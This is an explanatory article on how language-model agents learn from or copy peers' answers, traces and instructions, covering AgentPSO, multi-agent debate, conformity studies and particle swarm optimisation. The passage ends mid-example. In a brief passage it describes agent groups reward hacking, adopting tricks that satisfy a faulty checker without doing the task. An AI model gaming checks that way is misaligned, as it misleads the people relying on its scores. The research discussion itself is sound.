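# Learning from peers' reasoning or copying their instructions in multi-agent self-improvement

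## What agents can see of one another and what they can copy

In multi-agent self-improvement methods, several agents built on language models attempt the same kind of task and use one another's work to get better at it. An agent may see its peers' answers, written reasoning, scores, or instructions. It may then copy an answer or trick that scored well, or it may learn a method that also solves problems new to the group. Both raise scores on the practice tasks, so they are hard to tell apart.

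In *AgentPSO* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), when agents draw lessons from the group, each agent sees its peers' reasoning and marks but not their instructions. Whether it is right to hide the instructions depends on how useful each kind of material is to the agent that receives it.

### Two agents and a treasure chest

An *agent* here means a language model running under a written instruction, sometimes with tools and a memory. The model itself is the *backbone model*, and its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. A *skill* is an instruction written for reuse across many tasks, and can be anything from one sentence to a folder of files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how much skills help, defines a skill as an instruction file that may come with scripts, templates and worked examples.

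*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two agents running on the same model try to find the total number of gems. The original experiment gave them no starting skills, but for illustration, this example gives each agent one used by Hwang and colleagues. Agent A has "Solve the problem step by step," and Agent B has "First solve the problem, then review and improve the solution."

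Agent A calls the number of rubies x and writes the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), subtracting 35 from the rubies when the problem subtracts it from the diamonds. Its total is 175 + x + 2(x − 35), or 3x + 105. This expression doesn't determine x, so A tries a few values, chooses x = 40 and answers 225. Agent B works through the sentence in order and calculates 175 − 35 = 140 rubies, 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds and 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems.

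An agent's *reasoning trace* is the steps it writes before its answer. A checker that has the right answer adds a *correctness label*, which is "wrong" for 225 and "right" for 595. A and B are *peers*, meaning they belong to the same population and neither has special authority to teach the other. An agent's *peer observation* is the outputs, traces and labels it receives about the group.

A trace is text that a model produced, and it need not reflect how the model reached its answer. *AgentPSO*'s traces are whatever the model writes into a field named "reasoning". *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a case where traces probably left a good deal out. Giving a teacher model a larger thinking budget did not make its traces longer, and a student model trained on those traces completed 24.4% of a set of web tasks, against 41.5% for a student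 trained on the smaller-budget traces. The suggested hypothesis is that the teacher did more of its work outside the traces when it had the larger budget. A label records only that an output passed the check in use, so the checker would also mark 595 correct if the model reached it through two mistakes that cancelled out.

### What is left when the problem is solved

Du and colleagues then had the two agents debate. In *multi-agent debate*, every agent first answers alone, then reads the others' responses and writes a new one, for a chosen number of rounds. In the second round, Agent A adopts B's count of 140 rubies. It points out that the solution with 225 gems wrongly subtracted 35 when counting emeralds, but then makes the same mistake, calculating 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and 560 gems in all. In the third round, A says it agrees with the other agent and answers 595, without recounting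 the emeralds. The group now has the right answer, but it is unclear whether A could solve a similar problem.

With three agents and two rounds, debate raised accuracy on short arithmetic expressions from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, and on grade-school word problems from 77.0% to 85.0%. A majority vote among agents that never saw one another's work reached 69.0% on the arithmetic and 81.0% on the word problems. Later work has been less favorable to debate. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) argues that agents in the standard procedure come closer to swapping answers than to engaging with each other's arguments, and that much of the gain may come from repeated sampling and voting. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested three models on hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With all three, agents that corrected their own work in isolation matched or beat debating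 agents.

Debate doesn't change the agents, even if it improves the answer. On the next problem, A has the same weights and the same instruction, so it is as likely as before to take 35 from the wrong pile.

The same holds for LeaP, a finer-grained exchange that *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced. One model starts many lines of reasoning on the same problem in parallel. At regular intervals it summarises the progress of each line in at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a routing rule gives each line a few of the others' summaries, such as the four least similar to its own. The summaries carry no labels, so the model has to judge their worth separately in each line.

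LeaP is meant to rescue lines of reasoning that start badly. When a model with 14 billion weights had to continue from the first 15% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 19.88 points without LeaP and by 7.81 points with it. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, LeaP raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 79.69% to 85.83% with a similar number of tokens. LeaP improves accuracy on the current problem but does not keep the summaries afterward.

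An agent can store what it learns for later problems in a skill file or in its model's weights. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) point out in *From Solo to Social Learning* that a skill file is text the model reads when it runs, so agents can revise, copy and share it without changing the model. Hwang and colleagues take this approach, with agents that rewrite their instructions over ten rounds of practice while the backbone model stays fixed.

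The LeaP researchers also tried the heavier option of training the weights, because small models sometimes failed to summarise their progress properly or to reflect on what their peers sent. They collected solutions that a larger model had produced with LeaP on about 1,000 old competition problems, kept those with a correct final answer and short enough summaries, and trained smaller models on them. On the 2024 problems, a model with 7 billion weights scored 51.35% alone, 60.52% with LeaP, and 64.38% with LeaP after this training. Training on solutions written without any exchange gave 51.56%, barely above the untrained model's score alone. So the training seems to have improved how the model uses peers' notes more than it taught any new mathematics.

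### Four things to see, and two uses for each

A second chest helps distinguish copying from learning. It holds 200 diamonds, 40 fewer rubies than diamonds, and three times as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 840 gems.

If Agent A sees only B's *final answer* to the first chest, it can copy 595, but that is useless for the second chest. To learn from the answer, A would have to treat the disagreement as a sign of an error, recheck its own steps and find the misplaced 35. Models do change their answers after seeing only their peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to groups of five GPT-4o agents and examined the questions on which the group disagreed. Of the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agents saw their peers' choices without the reasoning. Of those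 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

B's *reasoning trace* gives A far more information, and more to copy. A can copy the lines themselves or just the sequence of operations (subtract, double, add), which gives 680 on the second chest. To learn from the trace, A would have to extract something that still holds when the numbers and wording change. Comparing the two traces suggests one such method, which is to check the result by putting it back into the problem. Forty rubies are not 35 fewer than 175 diamonds, so this check would have stopped A before it answered.

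Incorrect traces also persuade agents. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues had a single peer give a wrong answer, using cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer merely stated it and 87.0% of the time when the peer added a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted it less often, but the false argument raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus.

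The *correctness label* is therefore useful for directing the comparison, since A can use it to decide which trace to search for a method and which to search for the mistake. An agent cannot copy the label itself, but it can copy whatever the label rewarded, which is a worse use of it. If the checker accepts a bare number and rejects a sentence containing it, A may start printing only bare numbers. In worse cases, a group adopts tricks that satisfy a faulty check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

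Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, measured something similar using stored runs instead of a live group of peers. They had a model write skills from earlier attempts at command-line tasks, either with or without labels showing which attempts had succeeded. When every attempt had succeeded, removing the labels made little difference. When three had succeeded and two had failed, Google's Gemini solved 74.6% of the tasks using skills written from labelled attempts and 40.0% using skills written from unlabelled ones. It solved 50.0% with no skill, so the unlabelled failures made the skills worse than having none.

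Finally, A can copy B's *instruction*, replacing its own sentence with B's direction to solve first, then review and improve. On the second chest, A may still make its old mistake, add a line saying it has reviewed the solution, and stop. To learn from the instruction, A would have to work out how to review a solution to a problem like this one and write that into its own skill. An instruction can also contain an answer. A skill with the line "a chest with 175 diamonds holds 595 gems" would raise A's score on the first chest but not help with the second. Li and colleagues screen such material out of their benchmark because they consider a skill of this kind a hidden answer key.

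Seeing one of the four kinds of material can also reveal something about another. *Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hidden skill leaves recurring patterns in an agent's visible behaviour, so withholding the skill's text does not fully hide its content.

### Should agents see one another's instructions?

Hwang and colleagues leave peers' skills out of the peer observation because an agent may move towards a text that scores well without picking up the reasoning that made it score. (Every agent still receives the population's best skill by another route, later in the algorithm.) In the example, A can tell from B's score that B's sentence did well, but not which part of the sentence mattered, or whether any part did. B's trace contains no review, and its skill may have had no effect on its right answer.

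There is good evidence that agents do not always follow a text they have. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill available, and scored how closely the agents followed the skill's procedure. Even in runs where the agent had opened the skill file, the best score for carrying out the prescribed steps was 0.638 out of 1. Jiang and colleagues classified 10.0% of their runs with skills as cases where the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance. Following a text too closely also causes problems. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that copied a skill's template almost word for word. In another case, the agent stopped at the skill's last step and skipped the validation that it performed when it had no skill.

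One argument for copying is that a good instruction already states useful behaviour compactly, so an agent can adopt it without repeating the search that produced it. In tests by Li and colleagues, well-made skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent. In the three pairings where agents wrote their own skills, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. Jiang and colleagues found that skills distilled from a set of runs beat cleaned-up records of the same runs by 6.06 points, partly because the records included failed attempts and dead ends. *AgentPSO*'s finished skills also raised average scores when Hwang and colleagues gave them unchanged to Claude and Qwen, models that had taken no part in the practice.

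Some of this evidence makes copying look better than it should. Contributors with expertise in the field wrote the benchmark's skills and people reviewed them, whereas agents in an evolving population have little besides a score to judge a peer's skill by.

Copying has fewer ways to go wrong when all the agents run on one backbone model, as they do in *AgentPSO*'s training. An agent there is just the model plus its skill, so if A copies B's whole skill, A will behave as B does, apart from chance. Copying can still fail if the skill scored well by luck, if A copies a phrase but leaves out the part that made the skill effective, or, when the agents use different backbones, if the text suits B's model but not A's. The group can also lose something even when each single copy is sensible, because agents that have all become B have fewer differences left to compare. Jha and colleagues found that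 copying did narrow the search in their populations.

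## How experiments separate copied answers from learned reasoning

Checking final answers doesn't show whether an agent solved a problem or copied the answer from a peer. To find out, an experimenter has to make a change that would cause a copying agent to fail but not one with a working method. The experimenter could change the problem, whether peers are present, or how much of their work is visible. Researchers studying human learning designed such experiments before anyone ran them on language models, and their designs carry over fairly well.

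### Trick questions, safe boxes and totem poles

*Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) used three puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, people have to find the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat is a dollar dearer. The correct answer is 5 cents. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that, in a separate sample, 68.1% of people said 10 cents and 28.3% got it right.

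Twenty people took part in each of five sessions, and everyone answered each puzzle five times. They gave their first answer alone. Before each later attempt, they could see what their neighbours in a computer network had answered, but not whether those answers were correct. Every correct answer earned money. In one session nobody had any neighbours, as a baseline. The other four used differently shaped networks, from one in which everyone saw everyone else's answers to one made up of tight clusters.

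If people merely copy answers, the share of correct answers should rise over the five attempts at a puzzle, and the gain should disappear on the next puzzle. If a neighbour's surprising answer makes people think harder, they should also do better on their first attempt at the next puzzle, before they have seen anyone else's answer. Rahwan and colleagues found the rise within puzzles in every network except the clustered one, but no improvement over the baseline on first attempts in any network. This surprised them, because other researchers had prompted more analytical thinking with cues as slight as a hard-to-read font.

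The puzzles differ in difficulty. In the separate sample, 55.0% of people solved the puzzle about machines making widgets, nearly twice the share that solved the one about the bat and ball. The experiment therefore needs a baseline group that attempts the same puzzles without neighbours, since a change in results from one puzzle to the next could otherwise reflect difficulty rather than the neighbours' influence.

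There are three reasons not to read too much into the missing improvement. Each kind of network had only one session of 20 people, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The puzzles share no method beyond distrusting the first answer that comes to mind, so it is hard to apply what one puzzle teaches to the next. Participants also saw answers without reasons. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, studies of group problem-solving suggest that the strength of an argument predicts whether a mistaken majority changes its mind, and that simply presenting the correct answer does not.

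Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, gave people a series of puzzles that shared a rule they could discover and reuse. On a screen, participants dropped four keys into the four slots of a safe box, and only one of the 24 possible orders opened it. The keys and the box had coloured triangles, and participants found the right order by matching the colours in a fixed pattern that they had to work out. Each new box came with new keys and colours, so the solution to one box was useless on the next, but anyone who knew the pattern could open them all. Participants had 40 trials and earned 50 cents for each box they opened.

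Some people worked alone, and others worked in groups of four without talking. When one member of a group opened a box, those still stuck on it saw the winning order on their next trial. They never saw one another's failures. After 30 trials the experimenters removed this help without warning, and everyone worked alone for the last ten.

Derex and Boyd estimated that, with the easier of two patterns, people in groups had a 0.99 probability of opening the box at trial 30, compared with 0.34 for people working alone. At trial 40 the probabilities were 0.57 and 0.42, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Most of the groups' earlier lead had come from solutions that someone else supplied.

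Derex and Boyd also counted how many successes people needed before they were more likely than not to have inferred the pattern. People working alone needed three. People in groups needed seven while everyone was still searching, and 23 once another member had found the pattern and kept supplying solutions. Derex and Boyd conclude that people put less effort into understanding each success when others provide solutions. The figure of 23 probably overstates the effect, because it excludes the quickest member of each group, while the figure for people working alone excludes only those who never opened a box.

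The harder pattern changed the result. Only 3 of the 40 people working alone found it, and 28% of them never opened a box. About a third of the people in groups could report the rule at the end, and the groups kept their lead after the help stopped. In eight of the 14 groups somebody found the pattern, always after seeing other members' solutions. People in groups seem to have made little effort here too, but they had examples to think about, and most people working alone did not. For agents, this suggests that peers' successes are most valuable on problems an agent rarely solves by itself, even if it studies them less closely than its own successes.

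In an earlier experiment, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) varied how much people could see of one another's successes. Players combined six raw materials into simple tools, then better tools, and eventually logs for a totem pole, which took at least eight inventions. Some players worked alone. Others were in groups of six and could see either only the items that other members had made or also the combinations that produced them.

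| What players could see of others' work | Built a totem pole | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 181 |
| Items only | 65% | 654 |
| Items and how to make them | 87% | 1,461 |

The best player working alone scored 1,250. Nobody who saw only items beat that score, but 70% of those who also saw the combinations matched or beat it.

Derex and Boyd are careful to say that they compared players who saw the combinations, and could simply reproduce an item, with players who had to infer the missing steps. The experimenters never took the combinations away at the end to test players without them, so the better-informed players may have understood no more than anyone else. The result is weaker support for showing agents their peers' reasoning traces than it appears.

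In Derex and Boyd's simulations, which are more informative about reasoning, groups of six bots could use everything another bot discovered but chose their own combinations at random. These groups averaged 99 points, barely half the average of people working alone. Access to others' discoveries helped little when players chose what to try next at random.

### What one model takes from another's reasoning

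A reasoning trace usually contains both a method and the final answer, which the totem game kept separate. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated them by cutting traces short. Three stronger models, the providers, wrote traces for a set of problems. Four weaker models, the receivers, then attempted the same problems with access to a provider's trace.

Receivers given complete traces appear to have learned a great deal. On AIME competition problems, their accuracy came within an average of 0.17 points of the providers' accuracy. The providers solved at least 70% of these problems, while the weakest receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 15.56% without help.

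To find out what the receivers were using, Cheng and colleagues split each trace into ten parts of roughly equal length. They gave a receiver increasingly long opening sections, or *prefixes*, starting with the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. The receiver either had to answer immediately (*force-answer* mode) or could continue the reasoning before answering (*free-generation* mode). For each problem, the researchers compared the shortest prefix that led to a correct answer with the point where the correct answer first appeared in the trace.

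Suppose the prefix of Agent B's trace from the treasure-chest problem ends after "175 − 35 = 140 rubies". An agent that has to answer immediately will probably fail, but one that can continue reasoning only has to work out the emeralds and the total. If the prefix includes the final answer, 595, both agents can answer correctly by copying it.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so they are hard to guess. When receivers had to respond immediately (force-answer mode), 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace contained the answer. When they could keep working (free-generation mode), 88.11% came before that point. Receivers mostly copied the answer in force-answer mode, but in free-generation mode they mostly used the trace as a starting point for their own reasoning.

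The trace may not have helped in some of those early successes, since the receivers could solve between 15.56% and 45.56% of the problems alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 prefixes from cases in which the receiver failed without a prefix but succeeded with one before the answer appeared. Nearly half of these prefixes offered an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into cases, and nearly half offered intermediate results. The split is approximate, since a language model did most of the sorting and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 cases they checked.

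The pattern was different on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. In force-answer mode, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. But an early correct answer is weak evidence that a receiver used the trace, because the receivers could guess and scored between 40.73% and 63.41% on their own. Their accuracies also differed before they had seen any of the trace, whereas on AIME the receivers' accuracies rose almost in step, as one would expect if they were all reading the same number.

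ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, like a table to fill in. In force-answer mode, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the complete solution had appeared, but by then the trace already contained an average of 82.8% of the parts, so the receivers had little left to work out. They had far more left to work out in free-generation mode, where they had seen only 37.7% of the parts when they first succeeded.

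In all of this work, the receiver is solving the same problem as the trace. Cheng and colleagues show that a model can build on part of another's solution, which is more than copying an answer, but they did not test whether the model does better on the next problem. The providers were also stronger than the receivers. In a population of peers, the provider is as likely to be no better than the receiver as to be stronger, and its trace may be wrong.

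### When the peers are wrong

Several recent experiments measure *conformity*, which here means that a model replaces its own answer with one its peers gave. They usually have the model answer alone, then show it simulated peers who all give the same wrong answer, and ask it again.

How often models give in to wrong peers varies widely. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found an average rate of 13.3% across 12 open models facing seven wrong peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models with four wrong peers. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, 54.8% on the hard science questions of GPQA, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small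 models with six peers. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers overall, but the rate was 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

This spread depends partly on whether a model can check the answer itself. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 between the models' accuracy in a subject and their conformity in it. A model's number of active parameters did not predict its conformity. Lucky guesses inflate the conformity rates, because an answer picked at random is easy to overturn. When the researchers counted only answers that models had kept despite one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

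When agents abandoned their answers, they switched to the exact answer their peers had given in 84% to 89% of cases, even on SimpleQA, which has no options to choose from. Matching wrong answers are a useful sign of copying in general, because two agents are much less likely to reach the same arbitrary wrong answer independently than the same right one.

Agents sometimes change their answers without any influence from peers. When Hao and colleagues asked their GPT-4o agents to reconsider without showing them anyone else's answer, 37% of the answers changed. An experiment that attributes every change after a discussion to peers will greatly overstate the peers' effect.

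It is less clear whether peers do more harm than good. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 15.6% of right answers became wrong when peers were split, and 62.9% did when peers were unanimously wrong. The share of wrong answers that became right rose less, from 32.7% with split peers to 51.5% with unanimously correct ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the questions a model gets wrong alone are probably harder. Hao and colleagues, using real groups of agents, found a small difference in the other direction. After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, agents that started wrong and had a correct peer adopted the right answer more often than agents that started right adopted a wrong one, by 8.75 points. The larger obstacle was a shortage of right answers to copy, since 49.2% of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone had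 no correct peer.

Unanimity makes a wrong panel more harmful. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one. Agents that have become alike are more likely to form unanimous wrong panels.

Showing the peers' reasons has mixed effects. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a one-line reason raised conformity to wrong peers by only 2.1 points on MMLU and by almost nothing on GPQA. Longer explanations can have a larger effect. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o adopted wrong answers more often when peers gave false arguments specific to each question, but also when they gave text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing. On the same selected questions, it adopted the wrong answer 64.8% of the time when a peer asserted that it was correct, and 78.2% of the time when the peer added this empty text. The empty text made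 DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the wrong answer and had little effect on Qwen3-Plus.

In 487 cases in the ordinary group discussions, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when it read the peers' reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. Full reasoning still had a slight benefit overall. On questions where the group disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.87% with the reasoning and 44.48% with the answers alone.

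A model's own reasoning is a more dependable protection, at least on problems it can reason through. When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, conformity fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity could also fall because models reject peers' answers whether right or wrong, so Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models accepted correct peers' answers after making a mistake. Their strongest instruction to stand firm preserved 7.9 points' worth of correct answers on MMLU but reduced accepted corrections by 15.3 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved both measures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, in subjects such as mathematics where a model can work out the answer, but not in subjects that depend on recall. Qu and colleagues found no reliable improvement from step-by-step reasoning in their smaller models.

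Agents may struggle to use good information when they see only a peer's answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage of text, but only two of the passages contained useful evidence. The agents then read one another's answers, but not the passages or any reasons. When a Qwen3-32B agent disagreed with the peer it consulted, it ended up with the peer's answer about a quarter of the time. Storing a record of which peers had been helpful led agents to consult better-informed peers more often, but Chu and colleagues detected no gain in accuracy.

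### Five tests for copying

These experiments suggest five ways to test whether agents learn from their peers. None is enough alone, and each can mislead in a different way.

One test removes the peers. The agent works alone after a period with others, as in the last ten safe-box trials, and any drop in performance shows how much it depended on their help. Passing this test means less for an agent than for a person. A person who had copied the winning orders had nothing useful left when the help stopped, but an agent that has copied a peer's whole skill file still has the file, so the test detects copied answers but not copied instructions.

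One way to test an agent is to change the task, and what the result shows depends on how far the new task is from the old one. An agent that copied either 595 or the sequence "subtract, double, add" fails on the second treasure chest. The copied sequence would have worked if only the number of diamonds had changed. A problem about train timetables would show whether the agent has learned to check its results in general, though an agent could fail it and still have learned something useful about chests. Success on distant tasks shows that what the agent acquired is useful, but not how the agent acquired it, because a copied instruction may be a good one. The same doubt applies to *AgentPSO*'s transfer results.

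Experimenters can change the answer format by shuffling the options, asking for a sentence instead of a letter, or asking how many more emeralds there are than rubies. This can expose agents that have learned what a particular checker rewards. But an agent that reasons well can also fail if it mishandles the new format. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the receivers' remaining shortfall on ZebraLogic to badly formatted answers.

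Free-text answers add another difficulty because someone has to grade them. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had models write short answers in their own words and found that conformity persisted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the average estimated support for a chosen false claim rose from 14.2% without peers to 32.6% when all the peers endorsed it. They then had six language models grade the same answers with and without seeing the peers' responses. When shown those responses, one judge gave higher grades if the peers were right and lower grades if they were wrong, four did the reverse, and one barely changed its grades.

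The judges were also poor at recognising correct answers unaided. On a five-point scale, four of them gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong answers an average of 2.32. When given the correct answer, they gave averages of 4.90 and 1.60. A model that judges answers in a test for copying should therefore have the correct answer and should not see what the peers wrote.

One test is to withhold the stated answer. If an agent does better with a trace that stops before the answer than with no trace, it must be using something else in the text. The comparison with no trace is essential, as the MMLU-Pro results show. Withholding an answer completely is difficult. Deleting 595 from Agent B's trace still leaves "175 + 140 + 280", which gives the same number, and a ZebraLogic trace reveals most of the solution before it ends. Even a clean result applies only to the problem in the trace, so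 this test should be paired with one that changes the task.

A fair comparison gives each condition the same number of tokens, because reading peers' work uses tokens that an agent could use for more attempts of its own. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, five agents that reconsidered alone and then voted reached 77.35% accuracy with 4,469 tokens per question. Five agents that read one another's full reasoning reached the same accuracy with 7,019 tokens. A simple vote on the first answers reached 76.22% with 3,500 tokens. Matching token use shows whether peers improve results more than using the same tokens another way, and the same test applies to populations whose agents copy skills. It cannot separate copying from learning, because a copied instruction may improve results with few tokens, while a long exchange may teach something that helps only on later problems.

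### Where people and models differ

The people in the safe-box experiment changed as they played, whether or not they noticed the pattern. Debate alone does not change an AI agent, so testing the agent without its peers is informative only if it could have kept something, such as a revised skill or newly trained weights.

Derex and Boyd explain their results by effort. People may reasonably not bother to understand a box that somebody else has opened. This explanation does not transfer easily to models, which do not get tired and are not paid by the box. Force-answer mode produces something similar because the receiver has no chance to work anything out, but there the experimenters imposed the shortcut. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether an agent that can choose how much to reason will reason less when an answer is already in view.

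Social cues also shift models' answers much less than people's. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time, rising to 58% when it came from their own group and falling to 8% when it came from another group. The corresponding rates for the models were 13.3%, 16.7% and 7.6%. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect, so a test for copying should keep the peers' labels the same throughout.

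In Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, a single correct ally cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' tests of language models, an ally from the majority's own group made no difference, and an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's group. When Hussain and Nielbo tested models with peers that had no group labels, one correct dissenter modestly reduced conformity on MMLU, from 22.8% to 15.3%.

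Problems that are new to a model are also harder to find. Derex and Boyd invented their safe boxes so that nobody could bring an answer from outside the laboratory. Most tests of agents use public questions, which may have been in the backbone model's training data, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment. An agent may then solve a supposedly new problem from memory without learning anything from its peers. Writing new problems reduces this risk, as does running the same model on the same problems without peers.

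## How AgentPSO withholds peer instructions

*AgentPSO* rewrites its agents' skills using an adapted form of *particle swarm optimisation* (PSO), which searches for good solutions by moving many candidates towards the best ones found so far.

### How a particle swarm searches

The method grew out of simulated flocks of birds. In *Particle Swarm Optimization* (1995), Kennedy and Eberhart describe birds on a grid looking for a cornfield. Each bird had access to the best spot it had visited and the best spot any bird had visited. At each step, the program adjusted each bird's velocity towards both spots by random amounts. When the adjustments were large, the whole flock, usually 15 to 30 birds, reached the cornfield within a few steps.

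A "spot" can be any list of numbers that someone wants to optimise. Kennedy and Eberhart used the same procedure to train a small neural network with 13 adjustable values.

Each candidate, or *particle*, has a position x and a velocity v. Its *personal best*, p, is the best position it has found itself, and the *global best*, g, is the best position that any particle has found. The update has two steps, which Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell describe in *Particle swarm optimization* (2007) in slightly different notation:

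new v = ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

new x = x + new v

The inertia weight, ω, sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards each best position. The program draws r₁ and r₂ at random between 0 and 1 for every update.

Suppose a particle is at position 2 with a velocity of 1, its personal best is 4, and the global best is 10. With ω = 0.7, both constants at 1.5, and random draws of 0.4 and 0.7, the new velocity is 0.7 + 1.2 + 8.4 = 10.3. The particle moves to 12.3, past the global best.

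Overshooting is useful because there may be something better beyond the best position found so far, and Kennedy and Eberhart credit it with much of the method's success. They compare the global best to "publicized knowledge, or a group norm". If the pull towards the global best is too strong, the swarm quickly settles on a position that is better only than its immediate surroundings. One remedy is to arrange the particles in a ring, where each is drawn only to the best position among its neighbours. According to Poli and colleagues, this search is slower but less likely to settle on a local best.

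Particles always copy their peers to some extent, since they move towards positions that others have found. They can't learn from their peers' reasoning instead, because a position comes with none. *AgentPSO* adds a way to use the reasoning that agents write out.

### Replacing the arithmetic with text

A skill is text, so there is no obvious way to subtract one from another or add a velocity to it. Two earlier methods replaced the arithmetic with calls to a language model. In *Large Language Models as Particle Swarm Optimizers* (Shinohara, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each position was a solution, such as a route through a set of cities. The velocity was a prompt built from the personal-best and global-best routes, and the model responded with a new route. In *SwarmAgentic* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), each position was the design of a whole team of agents. A model diagnosed the team's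 failures, then compared its design with the best one in the swarm to find improvements worth adopting. In both methods, the model received the full global-best solution but no reasoning traces from the other particles.

In *AgentPSO*, the position is an agent's skill, and the velocity is a short text on how to revise it. Hwang and colleagues replace the two formulas with three calls to the model. If s is the current skill, O the peer observation, and d the *self-reflective direction*, which is advice drawn from comparing the agent's work with its peers', the calls are:

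d = Reflect(s, O)

new v = VelocityUpdate(v, d, s, p, g)

new s = SkillUpdate(s, new v)

| Call | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | The agent's current skill, its own traces and answers, and its peers' traces, answers and correctness labels | A self-reflective direction |
| VelocityUpdate | The previous velocity, the self-reflective direction, and the current, personal-best and global-best skills | A new velocity of at most 200 words |
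| SkillUpdate | The current skill and the new velocity | A new skill of at most ten bullet points |

The prompts for VelocityUpdate and SkillUpdate also include a description of the agent's identity and an instruction to preserve it. For example, this is meant to stop an agent that began by reviewing its solutions from turning into a different kind of agent.

The text version has no constants or random draws. Hwang and colleagues describe the inputs to VelocityUpdate as having equal weight, but the prompt only lists them, so how much each contributes to the new velocity depends on the model's response. Someone who wants to reduce the global best's influence can lower c₂ in ordinary PSO, but would have to reword the prompt in *AgentPSO*.

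The standard formulas have no equivalent of the self-reflective direction. When positions are numbers, p − x already gives the direction from the current position to a better one. A high score for a text doesn't show which behaviour to add, remove or strengthen, so Hwang and colleagues get that information from the traces.

Reflect also draws on more of the population than standard PSO does. Poli and colleagues explain that a standard particle uses only the single best position among its neighbours, although a "fully informed" variant uses every neighbour's best position. An *AgentPSO* agent receives work from all its peers, including those whose skills scored badly.

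### One round of practice

Hwang and colleagues ran four agents on GPT-5.4-mini for ten iterations. Agents A and B from the treasure-chest problem have two of the four starting skills. The other two are "Before solving, step back and identify the general principle or problem type" and "Solve while reflecting on assumptions and possible failure points."

In each iteration, the agents practise on 10 training problems and then test their new skills on 20 validation problems. The training and validation problems come from separate pools of 100, and another 200 problems are reserved for the final test. Each agent begins with an empty velocity and its starting skill as its personal best. The starting skill with the highest validation score is the initial global best.

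Suppose that in one iteration the agents must find every value of k for which the equation kx² + 4x + 1 = 0 has exactly one real solution.

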